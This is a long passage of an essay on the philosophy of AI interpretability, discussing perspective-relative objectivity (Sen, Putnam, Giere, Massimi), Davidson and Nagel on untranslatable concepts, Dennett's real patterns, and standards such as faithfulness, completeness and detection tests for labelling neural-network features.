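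Putnam doubts that an absolute conception is possible. Williams compared it to an objective description of a scene, which lists where everything is and so explains how the scene looks from each point. Putnam replies that physics could at most predict that people will produce certain marks and noises, but could not explain what makes them descriptions of anything. Similarly, nobody can define "supply" and "demand" in the language of physics, so physics alone cannot explain how the two are related. Putnam concludes that there are many true descriptions of the world in many vocabularies, and that none of them deserves to be called "absolute".

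### The size of the moon

How something appears from a stated position is an objective question, and different people in that position should get the same answer. Sen calls this *positional objectivity*. In his example, the moon looks small from Earth, and anyone on Earth can confirm it. It would not have looked small to Neil Armstrong when he stood on it, but only because he was in a different position.

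A claim about how something looks from a particular place can still be false. The moon is about 3,474 kilometres wide and 384,400 kilometres away, so from Earth it spans about 0.52 degrees. The sun is about 400 times as wide but nearly 400 times as far away, so it spans about 0.53 degrees. It is therefore true that the moon looks about as wide as the sun from Earth, which helps explain why the moon can just cover the sun in a total eclipse. The claim that the moon looks twice as wide from Earth would be false even if everyone on Earth believed it.

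A true claim about appearances can also support a false conclusion. In *Positional Objectivity* (1993), Sen imagines people who don't know how distance affects apparent size. They might reasonably conclude that the sun and moon really are the same size. Sen calls this an objective illusion, because anyone with the same view and the same background knowledge could easily make the same mistake. To correct it, observers have to combine views from several positions. For example, two people a known distance apart see the moon against slightly different stars. They can use this difference to calculate the moon's distance, and then use its distance and apparent width to calculate its actual width. Sen calls the result *trans-positional objectivity*, and thinks that this is what a "view from nowhere" amounts to. People construct it from views at particular positions, and there is no guarantee that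 they can always do so.

In the 1993 article, a position can be a place or a condition such as being colour-blind, knowing a certain language or having a certain concept. This makes it important to state the position fully. Most people find that the moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, but a camera records almost the same width in both places. Nobody can judge the claim "the moon looks larger near the horizon" without knowing whether it refers to human viewers or a camera.

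These examples suggest a standard for interpretability that does not require a view from nowhere. A description has *perspective-relative objectivity* if its correctness depends on a stated standpoint or set of concepts, but not on anyone's opinion.

### Perspectives and vocabularies in science

Philosophers of science have defended related views about whole theories. Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), starts from colour vision. People with three types of colour receptor see a scene differently from people with two, and neither group has a view from nowhere. But both kinds of vision respond to the same light and can be better or worse at telling surfaces apart. Giere argues that the same is true of instruments and theories. A gamma-ray telescope detects only gamma rays, so its picture of the galaxy is from that instrument's perspective. In his view, scientists can at most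 claim that, according to a well-confirmed theory or a reliable instrument, the world is roughly a certain way.

In *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018), Michela Massimi develops a version that focuses more on how one perspective can check another. Each scientific perspective sets standards that its own claims must meet, such as accurate prediction, and scientists working in other perspectives can judge whether the claims still meet them. For example, hydrodynamics treats water as a continuous fluid with a certain viscosity, while statistical mechanics treats it as a large number of molecules. A scientist using statistical mechanics can assess whether the claim about viscosity meets the standards of hydrodynamics.

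Putnam's *internal realism*, developed in the late 1970s and 1980s, holds that it makes sense to ask what objects the world contains only within some theory or description. His example is a tiny world with three individuals. Counted in the ordinary way, it contains three objects. Some logicians also count every combination of individuals as an object, which gives seven: three individuals, three pairs and one trio. The world does not determine which way to count, but four is the wrong answer either way. The number of features in a network may depend on a similar choice. One researcher might count a single direction for "car", while another counts a separate direction for each model of car, and either could still miscount.

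Thompson, in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content*, finds internal realism largely unsatisfactory because it relies on an idea Davidson had attacked, that a conceptual scheme organises the world. Putnam later gave up much of the position, but still held that different vocabularies can describe the same facts equally well. The counting example depends only on this weaker claim.

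### Does this make every description correct?

Sen raises the problem that any claim becomes correct once somebody describes the standpoint in enough detail. Suppose a terrified person mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun. If the position includes the person's terror and everything else that affected what they saw, anyone in that position would see a gun, so the observation becomes positionally objective. Even a racist's fantasies would be positionally objective if the position included all of the racist's mental tendencies.

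Sen replies that people rarely need to specify a position this fully, and that with a less complete specification the observation can fail to be objective. If, in good light, a person meets somebody carrying an umbrella, "that is a gun" is wrong. Sen also gives the example of a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where many people may believe that women are worse at those jobs. Living in that society makes the belief more likely, but others who live there can reject it and give good reasons, so it isn't objective even from the position of someone living there.

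This reply works only if people specify the position before they know whether it will make the claim count as objective. The definition of positional objectivity allows them to add details afterwards, so the purpose of the inquiry has to limit which details they include. For example, a court that asks what a reasonable person would have seen has a reason to leave out a witness's panic, while a psychologist who studies how panic affects perception has a reason to include it.

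Anjan Chakravartty objects to perspectivism from the opposite side in *Perspectivism, Inconsistent Models, and Contrastive Explanation* (2010). Chakravartty argues that facts about how a thing appears from different perspectives can be ordinary facts about how it behaves in different conditions, and that these facts don't depend on any perspective. The moon's apparent width fits this description. "From Earth, the moon spans about half a degree" mentions a position, but a person on Mars could accept it as easily as a person on Earth. If Chakravartty is right, perspectivism is less distinctive than its supporters think, but this doesn't help the sceptic, because a claim that states its standpoint can still be true for everyone.

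This also reveals an ambiguity in the sceptic's first premise. "Holds from no particular standpoint" could mean that the description uses no concepts that depend on a standpoint. The premise is then false, since it would exclude the fact that grass is green. The phrase could also mean that the description's truth does not depend on who assesses it. The premise is then plausible, but a description in human concepts can meet this requirement. The argument seems convincing only if one shifts between these meanings.

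### Could a network's concepts be wholly untranslatable?

The sceptic might respond that networks are a special case because their concepts might not translate into ours at all. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of this possibility. His argument is about conceptual schemes, which philosophers often describe as systems of categories that organise experience. Davidson treats a scheme as a language, or as a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so two schemes would differ completely if no significant part of one language could be translated into the other.

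Davidson asks what would make something a language with its own scheme if we could translate none of it. One answer is that it organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes inside it, and a language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in the world. If it picks out the same things as our language, we have a basis for translation. The other answer is that the scheme fits all the possible evidence. Davidson argues that this just means that the scheme is true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

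To show that we can't understand this combination, Davidson turns to the logician Alfred Tarski. On Tarski's account, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence in it, a statement of the following form:

sentence *s* is true if and only if *p*

If *s* is "Schnee ist weiss", then *p* in an English theory is "snow is white". In general, *p* must translate *s* into the language of the theory. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth in another language apart from translation.

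Partial failure is easier to imagine, but Davidson thinks it gives no clear meaning to "different schemes" either. Suppose a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use the word differently. The second explanation is more plausible if the companion has good eyesight and a clear view. To interpret anyone, we have to assume they are right about most things, and we can identify their mistakes or unusual concepts only against this background. But no general principle decides whether a given difference lies in someone's beliefs or in their concepts. Davidson does not conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, since if we can't make sense of schemes differing, we can't make sense of their being the same. Davidson still holds that truth is objective, because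 although the truth of a sentence is relative to its language, "that is as objective as can be".

Nagel replied in the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere*, and Edward (2009) reconstructs the exchange in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand some things that other adults can. He suggests that there might also be beings as far beyond us as we are beyond these people, who understand things we never could. Our general ideas of existence and truth would still apply to those things, even if we could conceive of nothing more specific about them. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* calls this outlook a radical realism, on which we might be unable to understand future conceptions of the world now.

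Edward thinks this explains why Nagel's view is intuitive but doesn't refute Davidson, because Nagel never addresses the argument from Tarski. Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation but still can't follow it, and tests suggest that this will never change. So even if we can state every truth in our language, there may be some we could never understand, which Davidson can accept.

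Neither side of this debate was discussing neural networks, and Davidson's argument does not transfer to them easily. It concerns speakers who hold sentences true, but an activation is not a sentence, and nobody has shown that a network holds its activations true. The argument therefore can't prove that every feature has a human translation, but it does suggest how researchers can make sense of a difference they find. Cammarata could propose that the supposed cat and car neuron detects V shapes because people can also see V shapes in the images that activate it. Edward's example raises the more worrying possibility that a network relies on a regularity people could write down in familiar terms but never grasp. Such a regularity would come close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of an untranslatable concept, even if Davidson is right about language.

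### Real patterns

Even if human descriptions can be correct, a researcher needs to distinguish patterns in the network from those that exist only in the researcher's interpretation. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) addresses this problem for beliefs. People predict one another's behaviour very well by attributing beliefs and desires to each other, but it is unclear whether anything in the brain corresponds to each belief. Dennett proposes that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are, and illustrates this with pictures made of 900 black and white dots.

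Sending such a picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots are completely random, no shorter message will reproduce them. But most of Dennett's pictures show five black bars, because the program that made them printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, before adding random errors. We can send these pictures by stating the rule and then correcting the errors. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

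Information theory shows how much the rule saves. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the corrections take on average at least

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

With 1 percent of the dots wrong, this comes to about 73 bits, plus the few needed to state the rule. With 25 percent wrong, it comes to about 730, so the rule still helps. With 50 percent wrong, it comes to 900, so the rule saves nothing and the pattern is no longer there to find, even though the same program made the picture.

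Whether anyone notices a pattern depends on the observer. Most people see the bars at once, but they would probably miss them if the same data appeared as a string of letters and digits. Other creatures might notice patterns that we miss. But whether the data has a shorter description does not depend on who is looking. Inventing a one-letter name for a particular picture would not provide a shorter description. Dennett points out that the naming system would have to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, and the names would then be as long as the pictures.

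In practice, a probe can seem to find a concept in a network when the knowledge is really in the probe. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German and studies the brain of someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could find a complicated combination of brain responses to letters that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb. The person still wouldn't know what a German verb looks like, because the knowledge is in the method of reading the brain. A powerful enough probe could likewise find almost any concept in a network. Researchers try to prevent this by keeping probes simple and by checking whether changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour. On Dennett's approach, a fair comparison would also include the length of the probe. Martínez and a co-author have since developed a more formal test of real patterns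 based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one thing from another.

A description can be useful and real without being perfect. Dennett imagines two people who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can make money, and Jones may make more because the simple pattern allows quicker bets. They may also disagree about which parts of the data are noise. Dennett accepts that sometimes no further fact would settle who is right, which is a version of W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate. But this doesn't make all patterns equally good. Dennett observes that although people have got rich by selling astrology's detailed system of patterns, no one has done so by betting on it.

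Not everyone accepts that predictive success is enough to make a pattern real. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better. Goedecke notes that one could take any of these positions about concepts in a network. Researchers seldom state which one they hold. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) judged that three of five machine-learning papers treated representations as constructions and none as structures that exist independently in nature. The sample is very small, and only one person classified the papers.

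### From a list of weights to a label

Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each either on or off. A single rule sets each cell's next state. The cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, will be on if exactly three are, and will be off otherwise. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the whole future of the grid. People who study the game also talk about "gliders", groups of five cells that appear to travel across the grid. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of such parts, using around ten trillion cells. The rule alone would be enough to predict the computer's next move, but only by calculating the state of every cell through a huge number of steps. It would be much easier for someone who knew the computer was playing chess to look for a good move.

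A neural network resembles this grid because its weights and architecture determine how it turns an input into an output. When a language model picks its words partly at random, they determine the probabilities. The list of weights comes close to a description from nowhere, because it contains no human concepts that a sceptic could object to, and any investigators who can do arithmetic could use it, whatever their senses and interests. It does contain some arbitrary choices, such as the order of the neurons.

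However, the list doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Reading a model's 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years, and the reader still wouldn't know why the model refused a request. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this situation. We can inspect every operation, but a formal account of the operations doesn't explain what the parts contribute to the result. By the sceptic's standard, then, the best description is one that leaves our questions about the model unanswered. To answer them, someone has to decide which differences matter and choose words for them, which brings back a standpoint.

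A label in human concepts can then be correct in Dennett's sense if it captures a real pattern in what the network does. Suppose that the imagined "deception" feature is active on 100 of 1,000 passages. Recording which ones takes about 469 bits. Suppose also that people judge 100 of the passages to contain deception, and that the feature is active on 90 of these and on 10 of the others. Someone who already has these judgments needs only about 126 bits to record where the feature is active, so the label captures a real pattern. But if "mistrust between speakers" also applies to 100 passages, and the feature is active on 98 of those and only 2 others, about 35 bits are enough. Both labels do far better than chance, but the second describes the feature better on these passages, and some of what looked like noise under the first label was part of the second pattern.

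Whether a description is good enough depends on its purpose. Zerilli argues that for people who want to know whether an automated decision was justified, an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something like them, is often enough, as long as it tracks how the system behaves. The "deception" label, with its ten misses, might be good enough for an alarm, but an engineer deciding whether to delete the feature would need a claim about its role that the figures above don't support. How faithful an explanation must be, meaning how closely it must match the model's actual computation, is a further question.

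Once a researcher has stated the purpose and the vocabulary, the description can be wrong in several ways. Other researchers who apply the same definition of deception to the same passages may not find the match. The label may predict no better than a trivial alternative, such as guessing that the feature is always inactive. The pattern may come from the probe, as with the German verbs. The description may also be an objective illusion. "In this collection of texts, the feature is most active on passages about lying" is a claim from a position, and any researcher with the same collection could confirm it. "The feature represents lying" goes beyond that position, much as "the moon is as large as the sun" does. If the collection is mostly crime fiction, every researcher who uses it may make the same mistake. They would need other kinds of text, or interventions on the model, to discover it.

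A researcher can always protect a label that fails a test by narrowing the standpoint, for example by deciding that the feature represents deception only in crime fiction, and then only in dialogue. Unless the researcher had a reason to choose those limits beforehand, this is like defending the witness who mistook an umbrella for a gun by counting the witness's terror as part of the position from which it looks like one. Each narrower claim may be true, but it needs to be tested on new passages, and the original claim that the model has a deception feature is still wrong.

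## What makes an explanation adequate

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually combines several findings, and it can be inadequate even if each label in it captures a real pattern. People judge explanations by four standards that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the model's computation. *Legibility* is how easily a person can understand and use it. *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour it accounts for. *Usefulness* is how well it serves a stated purpose, such as predicting or repairing mistakes.

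An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail the other three. Someone could copy out a thousand of the billions of multiplications that a language model performs when it refuses a request. The copy would be faithful, but nobody could understand or use it, and it would account for almost none of the refusal. Or suppose an image classifier recognises sweaters by the background colour, but its maker says that it detects sleeves. This explanation is easy to understand but false. It also doesn't cover the folded sweaters that the classifier recognises, and an engineer who relied on it to reduce errors would change the wrong thing.

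A network trained to imitate another may reproduce all of its answers, which makes it a complete explanation. But it may use a different computation, it is just as hard to read, and it doesn't show an engineer what to repair. By contrast, a hospital might have a formula with thousands of terms that picks out the scans its diagnostic model is likely to misread. Nobody can read the formula, and it doesn't show how the model reaches a diagnosis, but staff can use it to decide which scans to check again.

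Published explanations tend to fall short in less obvious ways. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) warns that an explanation can satisfy a human observer without reflecting the model's mechanisms. A faithful explanation may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who correctly find that one component retrieves facts about Paris but miss others that contribute to the same answer. Most circuit-finding methods also explain only one token at a time, so they can't yet account for behaviour that unfolds over a long answer.

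Circuit researchers have a test for missing components. Suppose that a model has two components, A and B, and that either one alone is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher finds A and reports it as the whole circuit. The report looks correct at first, because A still gives the right answer when the researcher ablates everything else. But if the researcher ablates A instead, the full model still answers correctly, thanks to B, while the reported circuit has nothing left. On the definition given by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a circuit C is complete only if

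|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every subset K of the circuit's components, where M is the full model and F measures performance. A circuit of 20 components has about a million such subsets, so checking them all is rarely practical.

### What an explanation should be faithful to

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A network that can handle inputs it was not trained on must have learned some regularity in its training data. On this view, the structure the network has learned and the computation it performs with that structure explain each output. They call an idealised account of this the *ur-explanation*.

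They support the idea with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. They argue that a network's success on new inputs would likewise be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers, claiming that an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the ur-explanation.

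Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow. A network's success makes it likely that it has learned something real, but more than one account of what it learned might succeed equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several algorithms that fit the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case the ur-explanation may not be very interesting.

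In their terminology, a valid explanation must meet four conditions. It must be *model-level*, meaning it concerns the network itself. A chatbot also includes software that picks words using the network's probabilities and may call a search engine, and this software needs a separate explanation. The explanation must also be *ontic*, meaning it refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails this condition because the aether doesn't exist.

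A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. For example, a heated metal rod gets longer because its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. The law that all metals expand when heated also explains why the rod gets longer, but it leaves out these steps. Correlations and purposes, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood, don't qualify as causal-mechanistic explanations either. Finally, the explanation must be *falsifiable*, meaning it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

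The explanation "the assistant lied because its deception feature was active" is model-level, but it is ontic only if the feature really belongs to the network. To be causal-mechanistic, it must also describe how the prompt activates the feature and how the feature changes the output. It becomes falsifiable once the researcher predicts, for instance, that ablating the feature will prevent the lie.

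Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *explanatory faithfulness* by comparing the explanation with the network one layer at a time. An explanation is faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i,

where xᵢ is the network's activation at layer i and sᵢ is the activation that the explanation predicts there. This is stricter than *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires only the same outputs. Suppose that a network computes 2(a + b) by adding its inputs in one layer and doubling the result in the next. One explanation describes exactly this. According to another, the network doubles each input and then adds. With inputs of 3 and 4, both explanations give 14. But after its first layer the network has a 7, where the second explanation predicts a 6 and an 8, so only the first is explanatorily faithful.

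This definition leaves several choices to the researcher, including how to measure closeness and which inputs to test. Someone must also translate a verbal explanation into numbers before it can be used to predict activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no method is free of theory. Using a sparse autoencoder, for example, means assuming that few features are active at once and that they lie along straight lines. The two also think that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. So they believe that the ur-explanation exists in the network, but they don't think anyone can describe it without relying on some theory and purpose.

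Faithfulness can't be the only standard, because a full record of every operation the network performs on an input is always perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the *straightforward explanation*. It meets all four conditions for validity, but it is no more enlightening than the list of weights.

### Choosing between valid explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between valid explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that should make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from several philosophical accounts of science and give formulas for most of them. The *accuracy* of an explanation E is the probability it assigns to the data researchers used to develop it, and its *fruitfulness* is the probability it assigns to new data. *Simplicity* can mean the number of things E mentions, the length of its description, or the length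 of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently.

*Co-explanation* measures how well E connects separate observations:

log₂ [P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose two features are each active in half of all passages. If E gives them a common cause, so that they are always active together, the probability that both are active in a passage is 1/2. Without the connection, it would be 1/4. The ratio is 2, so E gains 1 bit.

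An explanation is *hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, if no small change to it would increase

log₂ P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the complexity of E. This penalises exceptions that researchers add only to rescue an explanation. Suppose that the label "deception" fails on courtroom transcripts, so a researcher adds "except in court". If the exception takes 30 bits to state and improves the fit by 10 bits, the score falls by 20 and the exception isn't worth adding. If it improves the fit by 50 bits, the new label is better, and the original was not hard to vary.

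Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The straightforward explanation has none of them, because it compresses nothing, predicts nothing new, and usually fits about as well after a small change to one weight.

They also rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. *Clustering* sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats each group as a single case. A *compact proof* turns an explanation into a formal guarantee of the model's minimum accuracy. The proof is better if the guaranteed minimum is close to the true accuracy and a computer can check the proof quickly. Three of the ratings follow.

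| Method | Traces causes step by step | Falsifiable | Appeals to general laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | poor | good | poor |
| Sparse autoencoders | moderate | good | poor |
| Circuits | good | good | poor |
| Compact proofs | good | good | moderate |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a rubric to judge interpretability methods, and they find compact proofs the most promising. For the network that adds numbers modulo 113, the obvious proof would run the network on all 12,769 pairs of inputs, while a good explanation might make a much shorter proof possible. But nobody yet knows how to use this method to get informative guarantees for much larger models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate sparse autoencoders lower, partly because some of their features hardly affect the model's output. Circuit researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom explain how circuits relate to each other.

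The most doubtful assumption here is that simplicity is a sign of truth. This assumption works well if a network has learned a compact algorithm, as the modular addition network did. If a network relies on thousands of separate rules, a simple explanation will leave most of them out. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and that the risks often lie in these cases.

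### What legibility costs

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) measures how much faithfulness some legible explanations of image classifiers lose. The methods it studies explain each class by a few concepts, such as tyres and headlights for cars. Each concept is a direction that the method finds in the model's activations, and each has an importance score. To test such an explanation, researchers need a *surrogate*, a procedure for calculating the model's output from the explanation.

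Earlier surrogates did work that no reader of the explanation could do. One rebuilt the whole activation and passed it back through the model, and another was a small network with about a million parameters of its own. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate only multiplies and adds:

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂cᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖcᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the reconstructed score for class i, each c is the amount of one of that class's concepts in the image, and each α is the concept's importance. They compare these scores with the model's in two ways. One is the average absolute difference. The other converts both sets of scores to probabilities and calculates

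½(|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …),

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 at worst. Suppose the model gives "sweater", "shirt" and "shoe" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The error is 0.3, although both put "sweater" first.

Kumar and Ahuja first tried the competing tests on explanations whose quality they already knew. They used the weights in the model's own final layer as the perfect explanation. The error on their probability measure rose from 0 to 0.862 when they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and to 0.883 when they replaced the concepts too. The surrogate that rebuilds activations gave a perfect score even with random importance scores, because it never uses them. One version of the small-network surrogate agreed with the model's top answer 9 percent of the time for the perfect explanation and 98 percent for the completely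 random one.

They then tested seven existing methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top answer as the model (%) | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2 | 0.932 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3 | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6 | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9 | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4 | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2 | 0.195 |

CRAFT's explanations matched the model's top answer for nine out of ten images, but their probability error was almost the same as that of random explanations. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. In a separate test on a model that estimates age from photographs, the autoencoder's explanations differed from the model's estimate by an average of 3.67 years.

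Whether an explanation is adequate depends on its purpose. HU-MCD's explanations are good enough for someone who only wants to reproduce the model's top answer. But their ranking of the classes hardly correlates with the model's (0.149), so they would be little help to a doctor who wanted to know which other diagnoses a model had rated as likely.

Legibility doesn't account for all of the loss. The perfect explanation needed only one direction per class, so using few concepts doesn't by itself make an explanation unfaithful, though it is harder to find a few that people can also recognise. Some methods also have avoidable flaws. For instance, most look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, and these concepts work badly on other images. With more concepts, four methods barely improved or got worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off.

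Kumar and Ahuja tested only the final layer, where the model's computation is a weighted sum and a simple explanation can in principle be perfect. There is no such guarantee in earlier layers, so simplifying an explanation may lose more accuracy there.

### Do these explanations describe mechanisms?

Philosophers disagree about whether interpretability research can produce mechanistic explanations. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that it can if researchers work as biologists do, by breaking an ability down into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform them, and trying to rebuild the whole.

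Their main example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the classifier with the supposed cat and car neuron. Researchers including Cammarata grouped the neurons in the early layers by what they respond to and traced the connections between the groups. Neurons that detect simple edges feed into neurons that detect lines, which feed into the curve detectors. The researchers also considered whether the curve detectors only recognise particular curved objects, but found that they respond to artificial curves regardless of colour or fill. Finally, one of the researchers built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand according to this account. Its responses were very similar to those of the original detectors, which would be unlikely if the account were plausible but wrong.

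In a 2026 conference talk, *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein argues that it does not. A mechanistic explanation requires a system that researchers can take apart, and Stein points to evidence that neural networks are too structurally complex for this. Stein also uses case studies to argue that central examples from the field are not mechanistic explanations. Components A and B show how a network can be hard to take apart, since ablating either one alone changes nothing. If most parts of a network depend on each other in such ways, a list of parts and their functions won't explain how the network works.

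The curve detectors are good evidence that researchers can work out how part of a network works, but they involve only about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 3.5 million times as many. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur throughout a large network, and that a useful explanation need not cover every parameter. That may be right, but a success in early vision is weak evidence that the approach will work for behavior such as lying in a language model.

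If Stein is right, findings about features could still help people predict and steer models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a pragmatic position on which an explanation only needs to do that. Kästner and Crook want explanations to do more because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. The image model CLIP, for example, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this mistake, but it was easy to understand once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words.

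### Can people understand everything that matters?

A network that can be divided cleanly into parts might still contain parts that nobody can understand. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect this, since scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express a similar optimism as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. If the conjecture is right, few or no concepts would be both vital to such a model's behaviour and impossible to translate into human terms.

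The conjecture follows another of Deutsch's ideas. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and by analogy, people might be able to understand any comparable intelligence if they had enough time and good tools. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the whole field as guided by a similar belief, that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand.

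Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask others to prove or refute the principle, but it is still too vague for that because they haven't defined the class of systems or how to measure "most". They do suggest that the explanation should be fairly short and that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. This requirement is weak. If the length grew with the square root of the number of parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters needed a 1,000-page explanation, a model 100 times larger would need 10,000 pages.

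The principle requires only that people can learn a network's concepts, so differences between those concepts and ours are not evidence against it. If the cat and car neuron does detect V shapes, it slightly supports the principle, because researchers found a simple description of it after years of puzzlement. But researchers mostly publish the features they manage to explain, so we can't tell from published successes what share of the important features people can understand. A more informative test would be to choose features in advance by how much they affect the model's output, then record how many anyone can explain. The principle would gain support if that share kept rising with effort and lose support if it levelled off at a low value, although poor tools could also make it level off.

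Researchers who have only human concepts could still notice that their explanation was missing something. A colour-blind person to whom twenty cards all look alike can still conclude that other people see a difference if two of them separately sort the cards into the same two piles. Similarly, researchers can measure how much of a model's behaviour their explanation fails to predict, even if they have no concept for what it misses. If a second network can learn to predict this unexplained behaviour and people who study the same data can't, the behaviour contains a real pattern in Dennett's sense, though not necessarily one beyond human understanding. However, researchers would notice nothing if a human concept happened to match the model's untranslatable one on every input they tried.

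## Testing labels by prediction and intervention

Researchers can test a label by using it to predict when a feature will be active, or by changing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. Both tests can show that a label is wrong, but because they start from the human word, neither can rule out that the model uses a different concept that matches the word on every input tested. How much a successful test shows depends on which of a finding's four claims is in question: that the feature belongs to the model (structure), that it tracks a certain property (content), that it affects behaviour as described (role), or that its name fits (label).

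### Predicting where a feature is active

In a *detection* test, a judge, now usually another language model, reads the label and some passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. A good score supports the content claim. It also gives some support to the label claim, because the judge relied on the ordinary meaning of the label's words. It provides no evidence about role, because the judge never sees what the model does with the feature, and little about structure, because a direction that exists only in a researcher's dictionary can be just as predictable.

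A label can fail by having low precision or low recall. *Precision* is the share of label-fitting passages that activate the feature, and *recall* is the share of activating passages that fit the label. Suppose a neuron is active on 400 of 10,000 passages. A researcher reads the 50 passages with the strongest activations, finds that 48 are about chess, and labels the neuron "chess". But only 120 of the 400 passages are about chess. Another 100 are about other board games, 120 are about sports tournaments, and 60 have nothing obvious in common. Recall is therefore 120/400, or 30 percent. The full collection contains 200 passages about chess, so precision is 120/200, or 60 percent.

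A detection test can miss both problems. Suppose the judge can always tell whether a passage is about chess, and sees 50 passages that activate the neuron and 50 that don't. The score depends on how the researcher picked the passages.

| Active passages | Inactive passages | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 strongest | Random | about 98% |
| Random | Random | about 65% |
| The 50 strongest | All about chess | 48% |

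Random inactive passages make the test easy because fewer than 1 in 100 are about chess. In the last row, the judge wrongly predicts that all 50 inactive passages will activate the neuron, and does slightly worse overall than random guessing would.

Real labels have failed in this way. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, checking whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fitted its label. Even the labels that scored best in the study that produced them had high error rates.

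### Predicting how strongly it is active

*Simulation* is more demanding, because the judge has to predict the feature's value at every token. Huang and colleagues tested labels from a 2023 OpenAI project. In that project, GPT-4 wrote a label after seeing excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, and a model that saw only the label then predicted the neuron's values on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

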